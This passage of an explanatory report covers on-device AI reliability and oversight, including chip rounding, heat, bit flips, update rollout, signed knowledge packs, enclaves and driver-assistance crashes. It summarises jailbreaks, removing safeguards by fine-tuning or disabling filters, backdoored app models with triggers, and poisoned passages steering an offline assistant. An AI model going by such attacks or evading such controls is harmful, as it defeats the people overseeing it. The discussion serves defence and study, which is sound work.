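A developer who tests the exact file that ships usually tests it on a few devices, indoors, over a few days. Customers then run it for years on other chips, with other cameras and in summer heat. Its outputs can change because chips round numbers differently, cameras process images differently, or the stored weights become corrupted. Heat can also slow the device until its answers come too late to be useful, and the world can change until the model no longer fits it.

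### The same model on different chips

With 32-bit numbers, changing the chip rarely changes a model's decisions. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, moved text classifiers from a server GPU to an ordinary processor, and no label changed in 256 comparisons. When they also switched to 8-bit arithmetic, about 1.5% of labels changed on average.

A chip adds up the products of 8-bit numbers exactly, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. It then scales the total back to 8 bits, and chips do this differently. Suppose the total is 1,249 and the scale is 0.01. One chip computes 12.49 and rounds it to 12. Another stores the scale slightly less precisely, as 0.01001, so it gets 12.502 and passes 13 to the next layer instead of 12.

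*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) measured the effect on 1,000 images with a single 8-bit model file. Two processors with the same integer code agreed on the label for every image. Four pairs with different integer code disagreed on 35 to 42 images, although all pairs agreed on every image when the model used 32-bit numbers. As with compression, average accuracy stayed about the same. Car computers often run a task on two different chips and compare the results to catch faults. At these rates, the chips would disagree on about one image in 25 even when neither had a fault.

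Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, found the reverse on Raspberry Pi boards. Two 8-bit models gave identical outputs on a Pi 4 and a Pi 5, although the boards use different arithmetic instructions. A small 32-bit model gave slightly different outputs on all 1,000 images when only the software library changed, but every label stayed the same. The two studies are compatible if the differences Shin found come from the rescaling code. Both Pi boards ran the same version of TensorFlow Lite, which probably rescales totals identically on each, while Shin's software seems to rescale differently on different chips. Developers therefore have to compare outputs on each combination of chip and software they support.

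The worst failure Shin reported was on a Qualcomm NPU, whose software ignored the scales stored in the model file. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Quantizing the original model with Qualcomm's own tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. The compiler for another NPU, made by DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file, which is safer because a model that fails to compile can't be shipped.

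Some differences in output between chips are easy to remove. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, sorts them by score and discards those that overlap a higher-scoring one. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a detector whose outputs differed by at most 0.00001 between chips, which was enough to change the sorting order and therefore which boxes it kept. A fixed sorting rule solved the problem.

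### The same object through different cameras

Cameras can cause much larger differences than chips. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen and photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks with each. One model then labelled all the photos. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, at 59–64%, but it labelled 14–17% of the pictures correctly from at least one phone's photo and incorrectly from another's.

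The team then ran the model on five phones using identical image files, and the share fell to 0.64%. The remaining difference came from how the phones decompressed JPEG files, and it disappeared with PNG files. Most of the original difference probably arose before the model received the image, when each phone adjusted colours, removed noise and compressed the photo. Processing the same raw photos with two programs changed whether the model was right on 14% of them.

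These phones are now old, but the problem remains. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) describes measuring the cloudiness of water from phone photos. Even with the lighting and camera position fixed, phones were not interchangeable, and calibrating the second phone only partly corrected its errors.

Developers can also train a model to ignore such differences. Cidon and colleagues gave a model pairs of photos of the same object, one from an iPhone and one from a Samsung phone, and penalised it when its internal results for the two differed. This cut the share of inconsistent results between the two phones from 7.2% to 3.9%. The share fell to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photos per type of object, and to 5.1% with simulated changes in colour and compression, which require no second phone.

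### Heat and low battery

A chip that slows down because it is too hot usually computes the same answer, but later. Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, ran an object detector for 30 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan. The outputs were identical at every clock setting they tried. But at full speed the board reached its 85 °C limit and throttled 1,823 times. It processed 12.3 frames per second, down from 14.5 with a fan, so the time per frame rose from 69 to 81 milliseconds. A system that must process each frame within 75 milliseconds would pass a test on a cool board, then miss its deadline once the board heated up.

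Limiting the clock speed from the start can prevent throttling. When Marasini and Zhou capped the processor at 1.8 GHz instead of 2.4 GHz, it never throttled and still processed 12.1 frames per second. Their own software, which adjusts the cap to the temperature, was slightly slower but kept the chip about 7 °C cooler. In exploratory tests, adjusting the clock no longer prevented overheating once the room reached about 27 °C.

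An overheating chip lowers its clock speed, which mainly delays a language model's reading of the prompt, because that stage depends on arithmetic speed. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a model with 8 billion weights on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The chip began to slow down after 22 minutes. From 45 minutes on, the first token took 2.4 times as long to arrive as before, while each later token took only 11% longer. The chip returned to full speed only after a restart. Their software, also called ThermE, predicts how much heat upcoming requests will produce and slows down in advance. At 65 °C, a temperature that a computer in a car boot can reach in direct sun, it missed 5.7% of its response-time targets, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative.

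Battery power can also limit speed. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, a laptop on battery power limited its graphics processor to about 35 watts, although the processor is rated at 75. A test with the laptop plugged in would have overstated its speed on battery.

On some phones, the model stops running altogether under sustained load. *HybridInfer* (2026) reports that a phone running Llama 3.2 3B slowed from 14–24 tokens per second to 4–13 as it heated up. After roughly 4 to 12 queries in a row, the app crashed or the operating system shut it down. From the crash logs, the graphics software appeared to be at fault. The same failures occurred on a cool phone, so heat was at most part of the cause.

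An app can switch to a smaller model when the device gets hot, as *Sustainability Is Not Linear* recommends. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) simulated a robot that does this with its vision models. When deadlines were tight, the robot missed fewer of them if it switched early enough to avoid throttling. With 25% more time per frame, a simpler rule based only on response times gave more correct results on time. The smaller model makes its own mistakes, so the developer has to test it as thoroughly as the main one.

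Apps also have limited information about heat. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), the only heat signal available to iPhone apps took 26 minutes to return to normal after a long training run, but the phone's speed recovered in less than a quarter of that time. An app that switches to a smaller model when the phone is hot would use that model for longer than necessary if it relied on this signal.

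In *GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) simulated chip temperatures to test the software that runs neural networks in cars. They found 21 bugs and classed 11 as temperature-related, including delays and invalid numbers. They also argue that a slower clock corrupts arithmetic because additions don't finish in time. This is doubtful, since a slower clock gives the circuits more time for each step, and Marasini and Zhou's outputs did not change with clock speed.

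### A flipped bit in memory

A particle of radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In the usual 8-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes the stored number by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128.

| | Stored bits | Whole number | Weight, with a scale of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 00100101 | 37 | 0.37 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 00100100 | 36 | 0.36 |
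| Highest bit flipped | 10100101 | −91 | −0.91 |

A flipped bit can do far more damage in a 32-bit floating-point number than in a quantized one, because it can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Quantization therefore protects a network from the most extreme errors. However, *AFarePart* (2025) notes that low-power chips are more prone to bit flips because designers lower the voltage and include less error correction.

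Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, flipped random bits in the weights of small networks on a real microcontroller, one after another, until the network changed its label for a satellite image. Low-order bits caused most of the wrong labels. Flips in the highest bit of 8-bit weights tended to crash the program instead, which is surprising because a wrong weight would normally produce only a wrong number. Crashes are easy to notice, though. The layers nearest the input were the most vulnerable.

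The networks also tolerated fewer bit flips when each byte held two 4-bit weights instead of one. With one weight per byte, half the bits are unused, and flipping one of those rarely changes a label. Guimarães and colleagues conclude that packing two weights into a byte makes a network less reliable. But packed weights take up half as much memory, so radiation would hit them about half as often, and the real disadvantage is smaller than the difference in tolerated flips.

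Error-correcting memory, the standard protection, stores extra bits so that it can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, point out that the cheap hardware in small satellites typically lacks it. A single particle can also flip several neighbouring bits, more than this memory can correct. Ma and Bloom trained networks so that their weights followed a fixed mathematical pattern, which lets software find weights that no longer fit and estimate their correct values. In simulations, this roughly doubled the time before a network's error grew by 5%, while error-correcting memory extended it by a factor of 1.6.

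A simpler remedy is to reload the weights regularly from a clean copy, but this takes time and energy. Guimarães and colleagues plan to reduce both by reloading only the most sensitive layers.

### Analog weights that drift

Analog chips store each weight as a conductance, which is never exactly right. *Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks Using Memristor-Based Analog Computing* (2025) describes the errors in phase-change memory, the type used in IBM's HERMES chip. Programming noise is the error made in writing a weight, and read noise is the random variation each time the chip uses it. Drift is a slow fall in conductance as the disordered part of the material settles. A common formula for it is

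conductance at time t = starting conductance × (t ÷ t₀)^−ν

Here t₀ is the time of the first measurement after programming, and ν sets how fast the cell drifts. If ν is 0.05, for example, the conductance falls by about 11% each time t grows tenfold. The cell therefore loses the same share of its conductance between one hour and ten hours as between ten hours and about four days. Because ν differs between cells, the ratios between the weights gradually change, and the chip can't fully correct the drift by multiplying every result by one factor.

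*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) simulated an image-recognition model on phase-change memory one day after programming. Its accuracy was 44% without correction and 82.5% with a correction method that needs no retraining. With half the assumed noise, even the uncorrected model stayed close to its original accuracy, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the memory cells. The simulation covered only one day, which makes it weak evidence for how a sensor would perform over years of use.

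The conductance of resistive memory, another analog type, drifts fastest at first. In the model used by *VeRA+* (2026), the average shift grows with the logarithm of time, so nearly half of a year's drift happens in the first hour. A manufacturer could let the chip settle before calibrating it. But the spread between cells keeps growing, so VeRA+ adds a small digital correction. Conductance also varies with temperature, so a chip calibrated indoors may give different results outdoors.

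In noise-aware training, the developer adds random errors to the weights so that the network learns to work even when they are slightly wrong. This helps only if the simulated errors resemble the chip's real ones. Engineers are also improving the memory cells. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes devices that greatly reduce both drift and read noise. It puts the effective precision of typical analog systems at only 3 to 4 bits.

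### A changing world and an unchanged model

A model can become less accurate even if the device works perfectly. A road camera whose model was trained on summer images may have to work in snow, and a machine's normal vibration changes as its bearings wear. A language model on a phone has no information about events after its training unless an app supplies it. A software update can change how a phone processes photos, which alters the model's input just as a new camera would.

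Sometimes the only difference between the test and real use is how often events occur. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faulty machines and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound ones. If half the machines in the test are faulty, 95% of its alarms are correct. In a factory where one machine in 100 is faulty, only 16% of its alarms are correct, and staff may start to ignore them.

Shin's results show how much accuracy can depend on the choice of inputs. Eight versions of image-recognition models scored 9.8 percentage points higher, on average, on a sample of 1,000 images than on the full set of 50,000. Changing only how the software resized and cropped the images lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, about nine times as much as quantization did. Neither figure measures ageing in the field, where the inputs may differ much more from the test set.

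The usual remedy is to collect new examples, retrain the model and send out an update. But someone has to notice the problem first, which is hard because a device rarely gets feedback on whether its answers were correct. It can track how often it gives each answer and how confident it is, and report large changes. Confidence is an unreliable signal, though. In Cidon and colleagues' tests, when the model's label depended on which phone was used, the model tended to be about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

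### Which of these faults also occur in data centres?

Rounding differences are common in data centres. A graphics processor usually repeats its own results exactly, but processors of different generations may produce different results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models on accelerators from several makers and found that outputs deviated from the baseline for 0.2% of models on AMD hardware and 0.4% on Intel hardware. Batching can also change a server's results, as described earlier, but a phone that handles one request at a time avoids this.

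Bit flips also occur in data centres, but server memory normally has error correction. Throttling is less common because servers have better cooling, and analog drift is rare because few data centres use analog chips. Models in data centres become outdated just as those on devices do.

Data-centre operators can find these faults more easily because they run a few known types of hardware, can record requests, temperatures and memory errors, and can repeat a suspicious request on a second machine. Kasa and colleagues tested a version of this by recomputing a classifier's least confident predictions at higher precision, one at a time. Rechecking 22% of the requests caught all 44 labels that the faster settings had changed. Repeating the work on a phone would use more battery, and a second run on the same chip would not show how another chip would answer. If one phone model gives different labels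 for 4% of images, each owner sees only an occasional mistake, and the developer may never receive the data needed to spot the pattern.

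## Who can watch, correct or switch off a model on a device?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log every query, filter inputs and outputs, suspend a user's account, patch a fault within hours and withdraw the model. When the model runs on a device, some of these powers pass to the device's maker or owner, and nobody holds the others. Substitutes such as on-device filters, signed updates and protected hardware each restore part of one power, and many depend on a network connection or the owner's cooperation.

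### Who holds each power

A managed fleet is a set of devices whose maker controls the software, such as iPhones or Teslas. The table compares managed fleets, open-weight models on users' own computers, and devices that rarely or never connect, such as an assistant on a ship.

| Power of a cloud provider | Managed fleet | Open-weight model run by its user | Device seldom or never connected |
|---|---|---|---|
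| Log queries | Maker, if the device sends them | User only | Whoever can read the device's own log |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Maker, with a filter on the device | User, who can also remove the filter | Whoever set up the device, but the filter becomes outdated |
| Suspend a user | Maker, if the model needs an account | Nobody | Nobody from a distance |
| Patch within hours | Maker, but often over weeks or months | User, who may decline | Someone who brings the update to the device |
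| Withdraw the model | Maker, on devices that install the change | Nobody | Someone who visits the device, or an expiry date set in advance |

The developer of an open-weight model gives up the most control. Anyone can copy and share the model file, and the developer cannot recall it, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, can add protections to the service it hosts. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, those protections no longer apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can also get around the safeguards inside the model by fine-tuning it.

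Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch their models for every user at once.

"User" in the table can also mean an organisation. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can log and filter its employees' queries as a cloud provider would. It has to do this itself, because no developer is watching for misuse.

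If a device never connects to a network, the developer has to decide everything in advance. An expiry date is the only way to withdraw the model without visiting the device, but it also stops models that work well and that people still need.

### The case for leaving the user in control

Many people run models locally because they don't want a provider to be able to watch, correct or switch off the model they use. A provider that logs queries to catch misuse also collects medical questions, private drafts and business secrets. An employee could misuse those logs, a hacker could steal them and a court could demand them. A provider can also change or withdraw a model without much warning. A clinic that has tested one version, or a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment, may then be unable to return to it. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the file. *The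 Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety the restrictions are meant to protect.

These are good reasons to run an open-weight model, but they apply much less to a managed fleet, because its maker can still replace the model.

Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), Chung and Badhe, two Google employees, describe how an assistant built into an operating system can combine a calendar, emails and drafts, infer a sensitive fact and store it without using a data centre. An abusive partner who shares the device could also search the assistant's history, and an employer could read the logs on a work laptop.

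Chung and Badhe reviewed the public documentation of Apple's on-device models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Gemini Nano and Microsoft's Recall, which saves snapshots of the screen so that users can search their past activity. All four sets of documents described broad limits on data access, but none made clear whether users get proper notice whenever the system uses a tool or sends data elsewhere. The review covered only documentation, so it doesn't show how the products behave.

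### A safety filter on the device

Cloud providers often use a separate model to check prompts and answers. A device can do the same, but the filter competes with the main model for memory and time. Li and colleagues built one called MOMAT for compressed language models. It handles each prompt in four steps:

1. A network with 300 million weights turns the prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning.
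2. The software looks up the most similar prompts in several collections of harmful and harmless examples.
3. A classifier with about a million weights uses the similarities to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful.
4. If the probability is above a set threshold, the user gets a safe reply. Otherwise the prompt goes to the main model.

Without the filter, a compressed Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 32.5% and 28.0% of the prompts in two standard test sets, and Mistral-7B did so for about 68% of the prompts in each set. With the filter, all four rates fell to zero. The models refused 13–17% of harmless prompts on the same topics, and the filter didn't raise that share.

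The filter may still let some things through, despite a rate of zero on two public test sets. The owner of a device can try thousands of rewordings in private, whereas if the model ran in the cloud, the provider might notice the attempts and suspend the account. The owner can also switch the filter off. The filter is therefore more useful to an app developer for protecting ordinary users than for stopping a determined owner.

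On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, the search through 162,084 stored examples took about 150 milliseconds per query, which is short compared with the many seconds a local model needs to answer. Memory is a bigger problem, because the examples take up about 660 MB (162,084 × 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes each), which is a lot on a phone with 8 GB. The paper also gives a speed-up of more than four million times for a chip that searches inside its memory, but that figure comes from a circuit simulation.

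Developers can use an existing filter instead of building their own. Mistral, a French AI company, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

### What can a fleet report back?

Telemetry is data that a device sends to its maker about its own operation. A maker that collected every prompt would see as much as a cloud provider does, but users would lose the privacy they gained by running the model locally.

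Chung and Badhe propose a much smaller record for fleets such as a company's laptops. It would contain the software version, the region, the privacy policy in force, the type of task, the type of event and a scrambled code for wherever data went, but no messages, screenshots or inferred facts. The codes would change with each comparison period, making a device harder to track over time. Reports would leave out groups too small to be anonymous.

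Suppose an assistant starts sending data to a new destination after an update. An analyst could see the new destination by comparing records from before and after the update, without reading anyone's messages. The analyst could then check whether users received a notice and whether anyone had reviewed the change. Devices that send no record would count as missing rather than safe, because a broken or altered device may stop reporting.

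Chung and Badhe collected no data from real devices, so nobody knows how many problems this record would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. It would also miss most bad answers. If a model gave dangerous medical advice and the user closed the app, the record would contain nothing unusual, because no data would have gone anywhere new.

### How fast do updates reach devices?

Apple released iOS 26 on 15 September 2025. After 150 days, 66% of all iPhones and 74% of those introduced in the previous four years were running it, according to Apple's figures in 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). By 7 June 2026, nearly nine months after the release, the shares had risen to 79% and 86%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026).

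A model that changes only with a yearly system release would therefore still be out of date on about one iPhone in five after nine months. The true share may be higher, because Apple counts only devices that used its App Store on the day of the count. Urgent patches probably spread faster than yearly releases, since they are smaller and don't change how the phone looks. Some older iPhones can't run iOS 26, so the share of iPhones running it won't reach 100% even with more time.

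Repairs that need a garage visit are slower still. According to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, 60% of the vehicles that major makers recalled in the United States between 2014 and 2018 had received the repair by the fifth quarter of the recall. The regulator warns in its *2025 annual recall completion rates* against comparing recalls with each other, because parts shortages delay some repairs.

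Updates over a mobile network or Wi-Fi avoid the visit, but they may not fix the fault. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to improve Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers, and sent the fix over the air. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, then tested cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered. It found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The regulator opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked.

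A fix can also take several attempts. Tesla's Summon feature drives an empty car through a car park. In at least two crashes, snow had blocked the cameras and the system failed to detect this. Electrek reports that Tesla sent out six remote updates while NHTSA investigated, including three in January 2025. With ordinary recalls, every owner would have had to visit a garage for each attempt. By 2026 such remote repairs were routine. Tesla used one that year to fix delayed rear-view images in more than 218,000 cars, according to Quartz (2026).

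A faulty update spreads as easily as a good one, so makers often send an update to a small group of devices first. If a fault crashes one device in 1,000, a first group of 10,000 will produce about ten crashes, enough for the maker to notice and stop the rollout. Sending the same update to ten million devices at once would crash about 10,000. A device can also keep the old model until the new one has run properly, so that it can switch back if the new one fails. For a model with 4 billion weights at 4 bits each, the spare copy takes 2 GB of storage.

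When an update closes a serious safety hole, releasing it in stages leaves devices in the later groups exposed for longer. A staged release also depends on telemetry, because the maker learns little from going slowly if devices in the first group don't report their failures.

### Signed updates and checks on an offline assistant

A digital signature lets a device check an update even if it arrives on a USB stick. The publisher computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The device recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

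In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested signatures together with several checks on a model's answers. Their company sells software in this area, but they used open-source tools and published their code and data. They ran three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits per weight, on a Raspberry Pi 5 with no network access.

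The assistant took its facts from a signed "knowledge pack" of 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. A publisher can update these facts without replacing the model. For each question, the software found the three most similar passages and instructed the model to answer only from them or decline. The test had three groups of 100 questions. The pack contained the answers to the first group. The second group was about articles left out of the pack. The third group was trick questions whose topics were in the pack but whose answers weren't in the original passage.

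| Check | Caught | Missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines by itself | At least 91% of questions outside the pack | 29–53% of trick questions | Some correct answers |
| Validator rejects citations with no answer text | Empty replies, 30% of the smallest model's output | Wrong answers in a valid format | Almost none |
| Gate rejects questions with no similar passage | 88% of questions outside the pack | 72% of trick questions | 2–8 points of correct answers |
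| Verifier judges whether a passage supports the answer | Up to 5 points more of the trick questions | Most of the remaining wrong answers | 3–7 points of correct answers, about 2 seconds each |

The gate did poorly on trick questions because it measures whether a passage is on the same topic, not whether it contains the answer. A question about the year a battle ended will match a passage about the battle even if the passage gives no date.

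The verifier had a related problem, because 22 of the 7-billion-weight model's 23 answers to trick questions matched words in the passages, so comparing the text could not expose them. The study didn't check whether some trick questions had an answer elsewhere in the pack. This verifier was a small network that sometimes had to judge clumsily worded statements, so a better one might do more.

Together with the validator and gate, the largest model declined 84% of the trick questions. But 24% of the answers it gave across all the questions were wrong, so a user who can't look anything up elsewhere would still need to treat them with care. It also took a median of 50 seconds per question, against 22 for the 3-billion-weight model.

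The signature checks took about 4.5 milliseconds, while preparing the passages for search took 29 minutes on the device, so it makes sense for the publisher to build the pack and the device only to check it. But a basic check of the signature and hashes accepted six of nine faulty packs. These included an old version, an expired one, one made for different search software and one signed with a key that the publisher had cancelled.

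A stricter check rejected all nine in about the same time. It also required a higher version number than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, a key still in use and compatible software. The first version of this check accepted a pack signed with a cancelled key if the pack claimed to use the current one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake only when they reviewed their work.

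The rule on version numbers stops an attacker from reinstalling an old pack with known faults. It also means the publisher has to release the old content under a new number to undo a bad update. Expiry dates work only if the device's clock is right, which is a weakness on offline devices.

A valid signature doesn't show that a pack's content is true. The team added 150 false passages to a pack and signed it with the proper key. The 3-billion-weight model then answered none of 30 chosen questions correctly, though it had answered all of them correctly with the original pack. It repeated the planted falsehood 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave another answer once. The gate didn't help, because the false passages repeated the questions and therefore looked highly relevant. Thirteen of the 14 falsehoods also passed the remaining checks. The publisher therefore has to check the content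 before signing it.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that the device can log every step locally, including the version of the pack, the passages it found, the result of each check and the passage the model cited. An investigator could later work out why the assistant gave an answer, even though no provider was watching at the time. A later section covers legal duties to keep such logs.

A log kept on the device can't fully replace one kept by a provider. It doesn't show what the model learned in training, and someone has to fetch it from the device. Whoever controls the device may be able to delete or change the log. The log can also contain private questions, so it needs its own protection.

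### Proving what a device runs, and hiding it from the owner

Remote attestation lets a maker or employer check a device's software from a distance. The server sends the device a random number. A protected part of the chip computes a hash of the installed software, combines it with the random number and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The server then compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old report.

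When a device runs AI, the report has to cover the model as well as the operating system. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on attacks and defences, describes a design for microcontrollers with two signed reports, one about the device and one about the model.

A correct attestation report shows only which version of the model is running. If the approved model gives harmful answers, the device will still pass. Chung and Badhe make this point about Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where attestation can identify the software on a server but can't show that the software uses people's data appropriately. Attestation also needs a connection. A maker could require a new report every month and lock the model if none arrives, but then the model could lock during a long trip without reception.

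A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of the processor and memory that the operating system can't read. It can keep a model and the user's prompts secret even if malware has taken over the rest of the phone. But language models need gigabytes of memory and a fast accelerator, while enclaves are usually designed for small tasks such as checking a fingerprint.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) describes an enclave system that can use the NPU, tested on a small computer board with models of up to 8 billion weights. Compared with running the same models unprotected, the system took 5–28% longer on average to produce the first token and generated text 1–5% more slowly. A simple enclave without the NPU or the system's faster loading took roughly 4 to 11 times as long as *TZ-LLM* to produce the first token.

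Reserving memory for the enclave also slows other programs. In a test reported in *FlexServe* (2026), permanently reserving 8 GB cut the speed of a database on the same device by 43%, from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Both systems therefore let the enclave's memory grow and shrink as needed.

Few app developers can use such systems yet. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, found no widely adopted software that runs models in enclaves across different phones, model formats and accelerators. Developers would need support from the makers of the chip, the operating system and the AI software.

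### What changes when someone has the device in hand?

A person who holds a device has time, privacy and access to its storage. They can copy the weights, remove the safeguards, watch the computation or disturb it.

Copying is common enough that researchers have measured it on a large scale. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. In another study, researchers got the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps to work outside those apps, even though some developers had encrypted or disguised the models.

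An attacker can also change how a model behaves. In another study, researchers altered models in 54 of 116 apps so that the models worked normally until a chosen trigger appeared. Even an attacker who can't open the model file can learn about the network's structure by measuring how long the chip takes for each step. Other attacks waste power, and one raised battery use by 14–21% without making the model less accurate.

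Huang and colleagues point out that people can copy or examine a model on their own phones. Changing what another person's phone does is much less practical, because the attacker needs access to that phone or has to persuade its owner to install an altered app. One dishonest customer is therefore enough to expose a secret model. If that customer publishes the weights, the developer can no longer filter, suspend or withdraw the copies, just as with an open-weight model.

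The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues covers 44 papers on defences. Fifteen propose splitting a model so that only its most sensitive parts run in an enclave, and 13 propose ways to improve or extend enclaves. Eight cover ways to control access to the model, and eight cover ways to disguise it. This research does more to protect developers' property than to protect users from an altered model. Of the 44 papers, 27 aim mainly to prevent theft of the developer's model, and only three deal mainly with tampering. None offers a defence against adversarial inputs, which are small changes to an image or other input that cause a wrong answer, although six of the 17 papers on attacks are about them. Defences developed for AI in general may also work on devices, but the review searched only for papers about devices.

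The review gives few figures for what the defences cost. The ones in the table come from Huang and colleagues.

| Defence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the model's structure (ModelObfuscator) | Makes the model harder to recognise and examine | About 1% more time, 20% more memory, an app 3–60 MB larger |
| Disguise weights until the model runs (DynaMO) | Cuts the share of weights extracted from 98.8% to 52.5% | 28% more memory |
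| Tie the model to one app (MMGuard) | Stops a copied or altered model from working | About 0.45 seconds at start-up, and it failed on 6 of 43 apps |
| Hide a watermark in the model (THEMIS) | Helps the developer prove ownership of a copy | Up to 12.8% lower accuracy, and it failed on 76 of 403 apps |

These defences mostly add little overhead, but they also give little protection. A disguised model still has to compute the right answer, so someone who controls the phone can study it while it runs. The check that ties a model to its app runs on the same phone, where an attacker can try to bypass it. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, and it may not survive conversion of the model to another format.

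Keeping an open-weight model secret has no value, since anyone can download it. Its users still need protection from altered copies. A developer can easily provide this by signing the original file, but the signature doesn't cover the compressed versions that other people make from it, which are the ones that fit on most devices.

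## Can people stay in control when the device must act alone?

A vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 6 metres during a 200-millisecond network round trip and 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver may take to react. If a remote operator had to see a hazard over the network and send back a command, the vehicle would travel 51 metres before it began to brake. It would travel only 1.5 metres in the 50 milliseconds an on-board neural network might take to process a frame.

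One reason to let a device act alone is that there may be no time to consult a person. A device may also lose its connection, as a drone does when someone jams its radio, or make more decisions than anyone could check. For example, an implant that adjusts itself once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A person can approve each action, supervise with a veto, or set limits beforehand. A device that needs approval does nothing if the person is asleep or the link fails, while a device under a veto goes ahead even when nobody is watching. With limits set beforehand, nobody has to be present, but whoever sets them has to foresee the situations the device will meet. For weapons, Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) points out that the user may then not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

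### Driver assistance

A driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, correcting the steering and speed many times a second. The manufacturer decides on which roads and at what speeds it will switch on. The driver supervises the system and can override it at any moment with the wheel or the brake.

Drivers may fail to use the veto even when they have several seconds to do so. In 2022 NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for an average of 8 seconds, which is 240 metres at 30 metres per second. Detailed data existed for 11 of the crashes, and in none of them did the driver brake or steer between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of those 11 cars had given no attention warning until the last minute before impact,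 so most of the drivers had satisfied the car's attention check, which at the time relied mainly on force applied to the steering wheel. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for a person to react. Because NHTSA selected only crashes, these cases don't show how often drivers miss a hazard.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved both an inattentive safety driver and a badly chosen limit on automatic braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but kept changing its classification of her. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second at that point in case of a false alarm. They relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver had been looking at a phone.

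Cars avoid more crashes when they brake without waiting for the driver. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared crash rates for cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars with warnings alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars with both did so 50% less often. The study was observational, and people who buy safety features may drive differently, but that objection applies to both groups with safety features.

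There is often little data about what happened in a crash. Most new cars in the United States store a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data when they crash. Tesla also receives data over the mobile network, but NHTSA found in 2024 that this mostly covers crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired. Airbags deploy in about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

### Brain stimulation

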